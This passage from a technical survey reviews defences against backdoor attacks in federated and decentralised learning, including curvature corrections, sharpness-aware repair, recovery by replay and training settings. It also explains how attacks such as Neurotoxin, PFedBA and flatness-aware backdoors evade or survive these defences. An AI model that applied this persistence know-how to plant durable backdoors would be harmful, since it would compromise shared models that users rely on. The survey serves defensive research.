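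The score is most reliable for parameters that have no effect on the model's outputs for a device's own data. Their gradients are zero in every batch, and so are their scores. A backdoor could well use such parameters, because honest examples produce no gradient to change them.

Finding the right parameters would not be enough, because the noise has no preferred direction and does not restore the curvature that would pull *v* back. If an attack has displaced *v* by 1 in a flat direction, 100 noisy steps with η = 0.01 and *s* = 0.4 typically move it by about 0.04 one way or the other, and the average displacement is still 1.

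FL-WBC could still work if its small random changes to thousands of parameters damage both the backdoor and the ordinary task, and honest training then repairs only the ordinary task. If this is the main mechanism, the defence depends less on the null space of the honest loss than on how well the backdoor tolerates noise.

### Recovery after a burst of attack

Sun and colleagues tested FL-WBC with a server, 100 devices and small image classifiers. Training lasted 500 rounds on Fashion-MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. Ten honest devices took part in an ordinary round. Each round had a 10 per cent chance of being an attack round, in which five malicious devices joined five honest ones. This test was deliberately severe, because if a server chose ten of the 100 devices at random, all five malicious ones would appear together only about once in 300,000 rounds.

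The attackers used no triggers and tried to make the model misclassify either one or ten chosen images, none of which appeared in the honest devices' training data. When there was one image, Sun and colleagues counted the rounds until the model's confidence in the wrong label fell below 50 per cent. When there were ten, they counted the rounds until the attackers' success rate fell below the model's ordinary error rate.

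They compared FL-WBC with differential privacy, which clips gradients and adds noise to all of them. In the non-IID tests, each device had two blocks of examples from data sorted by class. The results below apply to both datasets.

| Images attacked | Data | Recovery with FL-WBC | Accuracy lost | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IID | 1 round | Under 5% | Over 5 rounds for the same loss |
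| 1 | Non-IID | Within 5 rounds | Under 5% | Over 10 rounds for the same loss |
| 1 | Non-IID | Within 2 rounds | Under 15% | Over 3 rounds even with nearly 30% lost |
| 10 | IID | 1 round | Under 3% | Over 9% lost for the same recovery |
| 10 | Non-IID | 1 round | Under 10% | Over 40% lost for the same recovery |

Neither the median nor the trimmed mean undid the single-image attack within ten rounds, even when the trimmed mean discarded 80 per cent of the updates. Combining the median with FL-WBC undid it within one round on IID data and within five on non-IID data, and reduced accuracy by less than 7 per cent.

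These are good results against an attack that had defeated both screening rules, and the comparison with differential privacy suggests that choosing where to add noise helps. But the abstract's "nearly no accuracy drop" is too generous, particularly for non-IID data. Sun and colleagues argue that the analysis extends to backdoors, but even if it does, the noise may not disrupt a backdoor as quickly, since the attacker may have trained it on thousands of triggered examples.

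Sun and colleagues also argue that attackers cannot adapt to the defence because they don't know the honest devices' data, which devices the server will choose next or what noise those devices will draw. But an attacker does not need to predict the noise if the backdoor can tolerate it. Random noise raises the backdoor's loss in proportion to the trace of its Hessian, which Neurotoxin made about 3.5 times smaller in the CIFAR-10 test described earlier. The same amount of noise should therefore do that much less damage to the Neurotoxin backdoor. An attacker could also add similar noise while training the backdoor. Sun and colleagues did not test either approach.

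### What the guarantees assume

FL-WBC comes with what Sun and colleagues call a certified robustness guarantee. It concerns how far the AEP, the displacement caused by the attack, moves between the attack round and a later round *T*:

E‖δ_*T* − δ_attack‖² ≥ (*PIs*/*K*) · Σ_*t* η_*t*²Λ_*t*

Here *K* is the number of devices in each round, *I* is the number of training steps each device takes, and *P* appears to be the number of parameters. Λ_*t* is an assumed minimum for the squared length of the AEP in round *t*. If the defence had removed the displacement completely, Λ_*t* would be zero and the bound would be uninformative.

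The guarantee shows only that the displacement changes, which does not mean that it shrinks. Doubling the displacement would change it by the same amount as reducing it to zero. The proof also assumes that the entries of *H*δ are independent and have mean zero. If this holds for every displacement, the changes do not tend to cancel the original displacement, and the displacement's expected squared length grows.

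Sun and colleagues also assume that the noise leaves a Hessian with almost no null space. They require the average of ‖*H*′*a*‖² to be at least *Ps*‖*a*‖² for any direction *a*, where *H*′ is the Hessian after the correction. With *s* = 0.4 and 100,000 parameters, the typical curvature must be at least 200 in every direction. At their learning rate of 0.01, ordinary gradient descent becomes unstable when curvature exceeds 200, so the assumption is hard to reconcile with successful training of larger models.

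A separate proof shows that training with FL-WBC converges. It assumes that every device's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Such a loss has no null space, so no attack on it could last in the way FL-WBC is meant to prevent. The proof also takes the expected squared size of the noise across all parameters to be *s*², but independent draws for *P* parameters would give *Ps*². Neither proof bounds the attack success rate, and both assume that a server averages the models.

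### Penalising the wrong curvature, or the right one

LeadFL addresses what Zhu and colleagues call bursty attacks, in which the number of malicious participants varies greatly from round to round. Bursts can happen by chance. If 25 of 100 devices are malicious and a server picks ten at random, a round has 2.5 malicious devices on average, but about one round in 15 has at least five. A screening rule that works in an average round can fail in such a round, and the damage remains after the burst.

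Each honest participant minimises a regularisation penalty along with its ordinary loss, while the server continues to screen updates. Zhu and colleagues describe the aim as making the Hessian, *H*, "nullified". Taken literally, that would help the attacker. Each honest step multiplies a displacement by *I* − η*H*, so if *H* is zero, the whole displacement survives. To remove it in one step, *I* − η*H* has to be close to zero, which requires a curvature close to 1/η, or 10 at a learning rate of 0.1.

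| Curvature | Factor per step | Displacement left after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 12% |
| 10 | 0 | None, after a single step |
| 20 | −1 | 100%, changing sign at each step |

Raising the curvature from 0.01 to 1 would remove most of a displacement within 20 steps. A curvature above 20 would make the displacement grow.

The abstract of *LeadFL* does not say whether the term penalises *H* or *I* − η*H*, and later descriptions do not settle it. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeats that the term nullifies the Hessian, while *FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says that it improves gradient stability. A penalty on *I* − η*H* fits the theory behind FL-WBC better. According to the AEP formula, a penalty on *H* itself would make attacks last longer, so it would have to help in some other way.

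Raising the curvature also helps only if honest training then pulls the model towards parameters without the backdoor. A backdoored model may already be at a minimum of the loss on clean data, and higher curvature around that minimum would keep it there. The formula does not cover this case because it assumes that the runs with and without the attack are close enough to be near the same minimum.

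Zhu and colleagues tested both targeted attacks and backdoors, so their evidence is more directly relevant here than the evidence for FL-WBC. One configuration used a nine-pixel trigger on Fashion-MNIST and Bulyan, a server-side screening rule. Under bursty attacks, adding LeadFL to existing server-side defences often cut the attack success rate (ASR) from more than 75 per cent to less than 10 per cent. LeadFL worked on both IID and non-IID data, and always reduced accuracy less than the other client-side defences they tried.

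They also prove a guarantee in terms of a certified radius, which is usually the largest disturbance for which a proof still holds. Its practical value depends on whether the displacement caused by a real attack fits within the radius. As with FL-WBC, the guarantee applies to a system in which a server combines the updates.

### What newer tests add

The curvature methods have not been adequately tested against two later attacks, A3FL and IBA, which optimise their triggers during training. The software for *BackFed*, a benchmark for systems with a server, includes FL-WBC, but Dao and colleagues report no results for FL-WBC or LeadFL. Yan and colleagues discuss LeadFL but do not test it.

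Yan and colleagues did test another client-side defence, FLIP, in which honest participants reconstruct a likely trigger and train the model to ignore it. On non-IID data, FLIP held the average ASR of a fixed patch to 4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 6 per cent on CIFAR-100, using the same type of network for both. Against A3FL, the ASR was 100 per cent on both datasets. Because FLIP does not use curvature, little can be inferred from these results about how FL-WBC or LeadFL would do, but they show that success against fixed patches is weak evidence of success against optimised triggers.

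The A3FL result may be too pessimistic. Dao and colleagues found an error in the attack's original code that let poisoned images take impossible pixel values, and fixing it made the attack much weaker. Yan and colleagues consulted that code when writing their own version, and they do not say whether they corrected the error.

A result from *BackFed* poses a more basic problem for curvature methods. On CIFAR-10, IBA's trigger reached an ASR of up to 60 per cent before the attackers had begun to poison the model, because it exploited features that the clean model already associated with the target class. The AEP was zero, since the attack had not yet changed any parameters. Even a correction that removed every later displacement would leave the model as vulnerable to that trigger as it was at the start. Defending against it requires changing how the model responds to such patterns.

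### Participants who do not cooperate

Huang, Ye and colleagues object in *Parameter Disparities Dissection for Backdoor Defense in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* that client-side defences depend on cooperation. Malicious participants will not apply them, and honest ones may not want to. They specifically mention Hessian-based methods, but they use the objection to argue for their own server-side defence and do not test it.

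FL-WBC and LeadFL are meant to work through honest training alone, so malicious participants who refuse to apply them limit their effect but do not defeat the idea. Suppose three of every ten models that a server averages come from attackers who always send the same displacement, in a flat direction. With no correction, the global model eventually takes on the whole displacement. If each honest device removes half the displacement it receives, the global model settles at 46 per cent of the attackers' displacement. If only half of the honest devices do so, it settles at 63 per cent.

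Honest participants may be more willing to apply the correction in DFL than in a system with a server. With a server, a device that applies the correction does extra work but receives the same global model as every other device, so its owner may prefer to leave the work to others. A DFL peer keeps its own model, so more of the benefit goes to the peer that did the work. But no one can require every peer to use the correction, and neighbours cannot easily check whether a peer has used it.

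Huang and colleagues also warn that these corrections may conflict with other changes to local training, such as FedProx, a method for non-IID data that penalises a local model for moving away from the global model it started from. In its usual form, this penalty adds the same curvature, μ, in every direction. The added curvature is centred on the model the participant received, so if that model is already displaced, the penalty holds it in place instead of removing the displacement. It would also undo some of the movement caused by FL-WBC's noise. A DFL peer that penalised distance from its neighbours' average would face the same problem.

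### Attacks that honest training helps

Curvature corrections assume that an attack leaves a displacement that honest training fails to remove. An attacker can instead choose a trigger that makes honest training strengthen the backdoor. *Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in PFedBA, an attack on personalised federated learning, in which a server coordinates training but each participant adapts the shared model to its own data. That adaptation can remove a backdoor, and several earlier attacks failed for this reason on Fashion-MNIST.

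PFedBA alternates between optimising the trigger and training the poisoned model. It tries to match the gradient of the backdoor's loss to that of the ordinary loss, and to make both losses low in the same region of parameter space. Let *g* be the gradient of the ordinary loss and *b* the gradient of the backdoor's loss. A small step of honest training with learning rate η changes the backdoor's loss by about −η(*g* · *b*), so when the gradients match, the step improves the backdoor as well as the ordinary task. For example, if both gradients are (3, 4) and η is 0.01, the backdoor's loss falls by about 0.25. If *b* is instead (−4, 3), at right angles to *g*, the backdoor's loss hardly changes.

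Lyu and colleagues report that PFedBA succeeded against ten personalised learning methods and six defences, two of which were run by the participants. They tested it on three image datasets and one network-traffic dataset. A correction that strengthens the effect of honest training would probably do little against such an attack, and might even help it, because honest training already moves the model in the direction the attacker wants. Noise might still disrupt the backdoor, but if the attacker has aligned the main and backdoor tasks well, honest training should repair some of the damage to both.

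PFedBA may be harder to carry out in DFL. The attacker would have to match the gradients of many peers whose models and data differ, and it sees only its neighbours' models. The attack would probably work best on IID data, where a gradient that matches one honest peer's is more likely to match the others'.

### When each peer corrects only itself

A DFL peer can run FL-WBC on its own, since the method needs only the peer's data and its parameters from the last two steps. The peer should restart the comparison after it averages with its neighbours, because the jump caused by averaging would otherwise distort the scores. FL-WBC already does this at the start of each round.

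Timing is a bigger difference. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, about nine rounds in ten were free of attacks, so the honest devices had time to recover. A malicious neighbour in DFL can send a poisoned model every round. If it does, the peer can recover within one to five rounds only after the attacker stops or the peer excludes it. A server might also face a burst of attacks when it happens to choose many malicious participants in one round, whereas a DFL peer with mostly malicious neighbours can face such attacks throughout training.

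The earlier ring model gives a rough idea of how much one peer can achieve alone. One attacker sends the same displacement every round, in a direction where honest training removes 2 per cent per round. A peer five links away then sends on 29 per cent of the attacker's displacement. Suppose a correction could remove a further tenth of what remains each round. The peer would send on 18 per cent if it alone used the correction, and 4 per cent if every honest peer did. A lone peer can therefore protect itself and its neighbours somewhat, but most of the benefit comes from corrections by the peers between it and the attacker. This calculation applies to corrections that shrink displacements, as LeadFL's may, but not to FL-WBC's undirected noise.

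The noise itself has a stronger effect in DFL. When a server averages ten models with independent noise of the same size, the noise in the result is typically 32 per cent as large as the noise in each model. When a peer gives half the weight to its own model and splits the rest equally among ten neighbours, the figure is 52 per cent. The same setting of *s* may therefore disrupt a backdoor more but also reduce accuracy more, so the settings from the server experiments may not suit DFL.

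Independent noise also pushes neighbours' models apart, which matters if they screen each other's models by distance. With the Fashion-MNIST settings, a device has 600 images and takes 19 steps per round, 18 of which can include noise. If nearly every parameter received noise with *s* = 0.4, noise alone would typically separate two peers' versions of a parameter by 0.024 by the end of the round. For parameters with a typical size of 0.1, that is 24 per cent of the model's length. BALANCE would accept this difference early in training, when its default limit is 30 per cent, but the limit falls to 11 per cent by the end, so honest peers could then reject each other because of noise added by their own defence.

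Raising the curvature creates a different problem when peers' data differ, because the steepness that pulls a model away from a backdoor also makes averaging with honest neighbours raise its loss more. Suppose the best parameters for two peers are 0.2 apart in some direction, so the average is 0.1 from each. With a curvature of 0.01, averaging raises each peer's loss by 0.00005. With a curvature of 10, which would remove a displacement in a single step at a learning rate of 0.1, averaging raises each loss by 0.05, a thousand times as much.

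## Seeking flat solutions and using Hessian-vector products

Averaging with honest neighbours does more harm where the loss has high curvature, which is a reason to seek flat solutions. In flat regions, models can differ slightly or pick up small transmission errors and still average well. However, the theory behind FL-WBC and LeadFL favours curvature, relying on it to bring a displaced model back. The flatness methods FedSharp and SADDLe work without a server, but the evidence that flatness removes backdoors comes from single models trained without federation.

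### FedSharp's penalty on large gradients

Sinha and colleagues designed FedSharp for noisy radio links. Each node on a ring of 100 holds the latest models from the 66 nodes before it. At most 33 nodes are malicious, so at least 33 of those models are honest. The node discards a model if one of its parameters deviates from the median far more than its parameters typically do. Of the remaining models, it averages the 33 with the lowest loss on its own data.

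The first test is suited to detecting an attack that changes a single parameter. On MNIST, it allows the largest deviation to be up to about 12 times the root-mean-square deviation. In a network of roughly 90,000 parameters, changing one parameter can push this ratio to 300, but a change spread evenly over 630 or more would pass. A backdoored model should also pass the loss test, since it does well on clean data. A node has 22 malicious predecessors on average. If all of them ranked among the best 33, they would supply two thirds of the models being averaged.

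The node then takes five training steps on a modified loss:

ℓ(*w*) + λ‖*g*‖² + (μ/2)‖*w* − *w̄*‖²

Here *g* is the gradient of the ordinary loss ℓ, and *w̄* is the average the node has just computed. The sum of the first two terms has the gradient *g* + 2λ*Hg*, where *Hg* is a Hessian-vector product. The penalty is high where a small change in the parameters would change the loss a lot, so it favours parameters for which leftover channel noise does little harm. Noise builds up as the learning rate falls, so λ grows from about 0.00005 to 0.0008 over the 500 rounds.

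This penalty barely affects a displacement in a flat direction. If the curvature is *c* and the displacement is *x*, the ordinary gradient is *cx* and the penalised one is (*c* + 2λ*c*²)*x*. At the largest λ, a curvature of 10 acts like 10.16, while a curvature of 0.01 is practically unchanged. *g* and *Hg* have no component in the null space, so nothing pulls the model back there. The penalty could help in those directions only by moving the model to a region with a different Hessian.

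The last term pulls the model towards the neighbours' average. As in FedProx, this slows the removal of a backdoor that the average already contains, but only slightly over five steps. With μ = 1, a learning rate of 0.03 and a curvature of 2, five steps of training remove 25 per cent of a displacement with the term and 27 per cent without it.

With 33 malicious nodes, FedSharp's accuracy was 93.5 to 94.9 per cent on MNIST and 32.8 to 48.8 per cent on CIFAR-10. The accuracy of Basil, an earlier ring method in which each node continues from the received model with the lowest loss, was 29.4 to 38.1 per cent on MNIST and 10.0 to 30.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. The attackers used the two untargeted attacks described earlier, so these results do not show how well either method defends against backdoors.

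Attackers do not explain most of the gap either. Basil rejected every malicious model in the random-number attack, and it deteriorated in much the same way with no attackers present, because channel noise had accumulated in its models. In the closest comparison, FedSharp scored 33.0 per cent and a version of Basil with some data sharing scored 31.6 per cent. Sinha and colleagues say a single run cannot establish that this difference is significant. They report no run without the gradient penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

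### Perturb first, then descend

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021 to help models generalise, gets a similar effect from two ordinary gradients. It computes the gradient *g* at the current parameters *w*, then computes a second gradient a distance ρ uphill, at *w* + ρ*g*/‖*g*‖. It uses the second gradient to update *w*.

SAM's second gradient is approximately *g* + ρ*Hg*/‖*g*‖, which has the same form as FedSharp's, with ρ/‖*g*‖ in place of 2λ. The weight ρ/‖*g*‖ grows as *g* shrinks, so SAM keeps moving the model when ordinary training has almost stopped.

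An example shows how this could remove a backdoor that ordinary training leaves alone. Take the loss

L(*u*, *v*) = (1 + 4*v*²)*u*²

The valley floor is the line *u* = 0, where the loss is zero for every *v*. The curvature across the valley rises from 2 at *v* = 0 to 10 at *v* = 1, so the walls are steeper at *v* = 1. Suppose a backdoor has moved the model from *v* = 0 to *v* = 1, and *u* is 0.001. The gradient along *v* is 8*vu*², or 0.000008, so ordinary training hardly changes *v*. With ρ = 0.1, SAM computes its second gradient at about *u* = 0.1, where the gradient along *v* is about 0.08. At a learning rate of 0.05, *v* halves in about 120 steps. If the walls were less steep at the backdoored end, SAM would move the model towards the backdoor instead.

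### Repairing a single backdoored model

*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses SAM to repair models that already have backdoors. Its method, FT-SAM, fine-tunes a single model on a small set of clean data, without federated learning. The tests used 5 per cent of the clean training data and covered ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet. The table gives averages.

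| | Before repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ASR | 95.7% | 38.8% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 91.2% | 91.8% | 92.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ASR | 89.6% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy | 56.4% | 55.8% | 52.2% |

Even with 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 data, FT-SAM kept the ASR below 5 per cent for all ten attacks. If 20 peers split CIFAR-10 equally, each would have 5 per cent of it, so the amount of data need not be an obstacle in DFL, but its distribution could be. The clean images in these tests matched the overall mix of classes. If a peer had very few images of cats, its model might lose the ability to recognise them over 100 epochs of fine-tuning.

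Zhu, Wei and colleagues explain the result by their finding that the neurons most involved in a backdoor tend to have large weights, which ordinary fine-tuning barely changes. FT-SAM therefore scales its perturbation so that, for the same gradient, a weight twice as large moves four times as far.

*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on curvature. They tracked the Hessian's largest eigenvalue while training a clean model and models with four backdoors on CIFAR-10, and found that late in training it was much larger in the backdoored models. They argue that fitting both clean and poisoned data leads a model to a sharper minimum. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) makes the same conjecture, based on the curvature of the loss on clean training data under six attacks.

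The measurements are better evidence than the theorem that Karim and colleagues offer in support. The theorem compares upper limits on the curvature, and a higher limit does not show that training ends at a sharper point. They also criticise FT-SAM for reducing clean accuracy and needing extra computation. Their method also seeks smoother minima, but discourages large changes to the parameters that matter most for clean data.

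An attacker can also seek flat solutions. Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) found in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* that a backdoor in a flat region can survive FT-SAM almost intact. On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning at a higher learning rate still removed one backdoor that relied on flatness alone. The backdoor produced by their full method, which does more than seek flatness, resisted this fine-tuning too.

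A repair may also be easy to reverse. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took single models that FT-SAM and other methods had cleaned. They trained each for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned, and the backdoors quickly came back. Models that had never had a backdoor did not pick one up as quickly. However, cleaned models kept a low ASR if the defenders had fine-tuned them on images with the real trigger and correct labels.

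Min and colleagues conclude that most repairs leave the model too close to the backdoored one, measured along a path between the two. This is a particular problem in DFL, where averaging moves a model in a straight line towards its neighbours' models. If a repaired peer gives a backdoored neighbour a weight of 25 per cent, and its other neighbours have models like its own, one round of averaging moves its model a quarter of the way to the backdoored one. A bigger repair would leave more margin against this pull, but it could also move the model too far to pass its neighbours' screening.

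### Flatness in peer-to-peer training

*SADDLe* (Choudhary, Aketi and Roy, 2024) applies SAM to decentralised training. Each peer uses SAM for its local steps, then exchanges and averages models as usual. One version adds momentum based on how the peer's model moves after averaging. In the other, each peer also computes gradients for its neighbours' models on its own data and sends them back.

The tests used very uneven data, with a Dirichlet α of 0.01 or 0.001. On a ring of 20 peers with α = 0.001, the momentum version reached 82.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.5 per cent for the same method without SAM. It also lost less accuracy when peers compressed their messages. On a ring of ten peers, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue was lower at all three stages of training that Choudhary and colleagues examined.

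The SADDLe experiments covered uneven data and compression but no attacks. Its tolerance of compression is weak evidence that it would resist backdoors, because compression errors are undirected and do harm by reducing accuracy, whereas an attacker chooses a displacement that preserves accuracy. SADDLe could still help indirectly, since it made honest peers' updates smaller in the compressed tests, which might let their neighbours clip more tightly.

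Ordinary decentralised training may already favour flat solutions a little. *Decentralized SGD and Average-direction SAM are Asymptotically Equivalent* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2023) analyses training in which each peer computes its gradient at its own parameters, which are scattered around the network's average. Together, the peers approximately minimise the loss averaged over a cloud of points around that average. To a first approximation, this adds a penalty to the loss equal to half the curvature times the variance of the peers' models in each direction, summed over directions. The effect fades as the models move closer together. The proof assumes that all peers minimise the same loss and that there are no attackers.

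An attacker could exploit this effect. The attack shifts the models of nearby peers more than those of distant ones, which spreads the peers' models out along the backdoor direction. Averaging would then favour parameters where the honest loss is flat in that direction, which is where a backdoor lasts longest.

### Replaying training without the attackers

A Hessian-vector product can also help to estimate how training would have gone without an attack. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PDLRecover*, use it to rebuild a model after some other method has identified the attackers. The remaining peers return to the initial model and replay the training rounds without them. They have stored the gradients that they computed at each old, poisoned model *w̄_t*, and they need the gradients at the recovered model *ŵ_t*. They estimate these as

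∇L(*ŵ_t*) ≈ ∇L(*w̄_t*) + *H_t*(*ŵ_t* − *w̄_t*)

Suppose a model has one parameter, the stored gradient is 4 and the curvature is 10. If the recovered parameter is 0.2 lower than the old one, the estimated gradient is 4 − 10 × 0.2 = 2.

The peers approximate the product with L-BFGS, a standard method that infers curvature from past changes in the model's parameters and gradients. To stop errors from building up, they compute real gradients in the first and last 25 rounds and in every 30th round in between, so a run of 1,000 rounds includes about 80 rounds of real training.

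Flat directions are less of a problem for this method than for honest training. It leaves out the attackers' updates, so it doesn't have to undo the displacement they caused. If the old and recovered models differ only along the null space, the correction term is zero, which is right because the honest gradient is the same at both. Any unidentified attacker still takes part in the replay.

PDLRecover is decentralised only in the narrow sense that it has no server. In the experiments, all 200 participants were linked to each other, trained in sync and averaged everyone's updates, so they shared one global model. Peers in a sparse network have different models and histories. To replay its own training, a peer would need the updates its neighbours would have sent without the attack, which in turn depend on what those neighbours would have received.

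To protect privacy, participants store each other's updates as secret shares, which are fragments that reveal nothing individually. Li and colleagues run L-BFGS on the shares and add up the results, which they justify by saying that the calculation is linear. L-BFGS is not linear in general, because it multiplies gradient changes by each other. The combined estimate may therefore differ from the one L-BFGS would give on the original gradients, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from its experiments.

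Between 10 and 60 participants planted a trigger, such as red stripes on images. PDLRecover restored accuracy to about 91 per cent on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 92 per cent on smartphone movement data. These accuracies were about two points lower than those from retraining without the attackers, but recovery took about a third less time. Li and colleagues report only accuracy, so it is unclear whether the trigger still worked. The attack was also an odd test of a backdoor, because with 60 attackers it cut accuracy on the image datasets to about 24 per cent, and its target class was "birds", which neither dataset contains.

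### More curvature or less

A flatter minimum makes the clean task less sensitive to an attack, but it also weakens the gradient that honest training uses to undo the attack. Suppose an attack displaces a model by 1 in a direction where the honest loss has curvature *c*. Near a minimum, the clean loss rises by about *c*/2, and each honest step with learning rate η removes a share η*c* of the displacement. Reducing *c* from 2 to 0.5 cuts the rise in loss from 1 to 0.25, but with η = 0.1, honest training then needs 14 steps instead of 4 to halve the displacement.

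*Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Koyejo and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem in systems with a server. Where the honest loss is flat, honest gradients are small, so an attacker can outweigh them with a small gradient. Suppose nine honest participants and one attacker have equal amounts of data. If the honest gradients for some parameter are no larger than 1, the attacker needs a gradient of just over 9 to guarantee that the average has the sign it wants. If the honest gradients are no larger than 0.01, it needs just over 0.09, which is much easier to hide. The paper's defence therefore checks whether participants agree on the direction of a change, and also trims extreme values.

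Seeking flatness can still remove a backdoor if it moves the model out of the backdoored region, as in the valley example. This requires the region to be sharper on clean data than a clean solution within reach. Measurements by Karim and colleagues suggest that ordinary backdoors often meet this condition, but Pham and colleagues show that an attacker can avoid meeting it. Both studied models trained directly on poisoned data. An honest DFL peer trains on clean data and acquires the backdoor by averaging, so its model may not be unusually sharp.

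Restoring curvature suits the opposite case, in which the backdoor lies along a flat direction and minimising the clean loss does not move the model away from it. The added curvature must be centred on parameters without the backdoor, which an already contaminated peer may not have, so the method may work better for protecting a clean peer than for repairing a contaminated one. A peer could in principle use SAM to leave a sharp backdoored region and then add curvature around its new position to resist the next poisoned model.

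High curvature in the backdoor's own loss would also help honest peers, because small changes to the model would then break the backdoor, but they cannot measure this curvature without the trigger. Neurotoxin lowers it, which should help the backdoor tolerate noise. Yet when Zhang and colleagues had a server add noise to a next-word model, an ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 to 13 rounds and Neurotoxin's fell from 70 to 41. Neurotoxin still lasted longer, but it lost a larger share of its lifespan. Zhang and colleagues suggest that honest updates already disturb the parameters an ordinary backdoor uses but normally leave alone those that Neurotoxin uses. Changing these rarely used parameters may therefore weaken a Neurotoxin backdoor even if the curvature stays the same.

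## Local corrections that need no second derivatives

Curvature methods are worth their complexity only if they beat simpler corrections that use only ordinary gradients. The simplest correction is to choose better training settings. TASER and gradient purification (GPD) are more elaborate, and filter what a peer takes in or subtract what a neighbour has already contributed. BaDFL (Yuan and colleagues, *IEEE Transactions on Computers*, 2025) also modifies local training, so Bouchiha and colleagues left it out of their benchmark.

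### Better training settings

Lachnit and Karame measured how well honest participants can limit a backdoor attack by changing only the settings of ordinary training. A server coordinated 100 participants, ten of them malicious, who trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on mildly non-IID data. The attack began after 1,000 rounds, when the model had nearly converged, and lasted 200 rounds.

The experiments also included three attacks besides A3FL. Chameleon makes the model represent poisoned images much as it represents images of the target class. DarkFed's attackers have no real training data and use synthetic data instead. FCBA extends the distributed backdoor attack by training on combinations of the trigger's pieces.

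The researchers varied one of the honest participants' settings at a time and let the attackers try several values of the same setting. For each value the honest participants used, the researchers took the attackers' highest average ASR during the attack. The table shows how many percentage points this rate fell.

| Change by honest participants | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
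| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| Passes through the data per round from 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 |
| Batch size from 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | Unclear |
| Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 9.9 |

FCBA's result for batch size is unclear because its scaled-up updates wrecked the model in some runs. The main task limits how far the learning rate can rise, but clean accuracy was comparable at 0.05 and 0.2. The learning-rate result fits the decay factor 1 − η*c*. In a direction of curvature *c* = 0.1, each honest step removes 0.5 per cent of a displacement when η is 0.05 and 5 per cent when η is 0.5.

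Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, appears to have little effect in the table, but its effect is much larger after the attack. The same increase cut the backdoor's lifespan by up to 96 per cent for A3FL, and the maximum reductions for the other three attacks ranged from 62 to 100 per cent. The AEP formula suggests that this is because a weight decay of λ adds a curvature of λ in every direction, including those where the data provide none. With a learning rate of 0.1, 37 per cent of a displacement in a flat direction remains after 10,000 steps if λ is 0.001, and 90 per cent remains if λ is 0.0001.

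Weight decay is a crude way to add the missing curvature without computing a Hessian. It pulls every model towards zero, so unlike FedProx, it does not hold a contaminated model in place.

Some published attacks looked stronger because of the honest participants' settings. In A3FL's schedule, the honest learning rate peaks at 0.02, declines gradually, then drops abruptly to 0.002 as the attack begins. Keeping the rate at 0.02 shortened the backdoor's lifespan, as described earlier, and cut the average ASR after the attack by about 42 per cent.

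Neurotoxin's learning-rate schedule for CIFAR-10 also helps backdoors last, because the honest clients' rate falls from about 0.2 at round 500 to 0.0001 by round 2,000. If the ordinary attack faced the same schedule, Neurotoxin's relative advantage may still hold, but both backdoors might fade much sooner at a higher learning rate.

Lachnit and Karame then looked for one combination of settings that worked against all four attacks. They recommend a learning rate of 0.15 that shrinks by 0.1 per cent each round, a weight decay of 0.0005, batches of 32 images and ten passes through the data per round. The attackers could retune their settings in response. With no other defence, Chameleon's average ASR during the attack fell from 72 to 12 per cent. A3FL's fell only from 96 to 85 per cent, although its average after the attack fell from 75 to 23 per cent. Good settings therefore help a model recover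 from A3FL but protect it little during the attack, and in DFL a malicious neighbour may never stop attacking.

DFL peers would also have to agree on settings without a server to distribute them. When Lachnit and Karame had each participant choose its settings at random, clean accuracy stayed below 25 per cent in four of six runs. They tested only image classifiers and always used a server. If DFL peers made ten passes through uneven data between exchanges, their models could move further apart.

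Bouchiha and colleagues warn that DFL results are highly sensitive to local training settings. Their default learning rate of 0.01 is a fifteenth of the recommended starting rate, so *BackDFL* may make some backdoors look more durable than they would be among peers with better settings.

### Filtering updates by frequency

TASER restricts which parts of an update can reach the model. Huang and Yang (2026), in *TASER*, designed it for swarms of drones that train together over slow radio links. Each drone treats its gradient as a signal, like a sound recording, and applies the discrete cosine transform. This rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. For a gradient *g* with *d* entries, numbered from zero, the coefficient of wave *k* is

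ĝ[*k*] = √(2/*d*) · Σ_*n* *g*[*n*] · cos(π(2*n* + 1)*k* / 2*d*)

For *k* = 0, the factor in front is √(1/*d*). There are as many coefficients as parameters, and the inverse transform recovers the gradient exactly.

The drone transforms the gradients from several batches of its own data and gives each coefficient a score:

score[*k*] = α · Σ_*b* ĝ_*b*[*k*]² + (1 − α) · |Σ_*b* ĝ_*b*[*k*]|

Here *b* numbers the batches and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term measures how large the coefficient is, and the second is larger when the coefficient keeps the same sign across batches. Suppose one coefficient is 0.5 in each of four batches, while another alternates between 0.5 and −0.5. The first term is 1 for both, but the second is 2 for the steady coefficient and 0 for the alternating one. If α is 0.5, their scores are 1.5 and 0.5.

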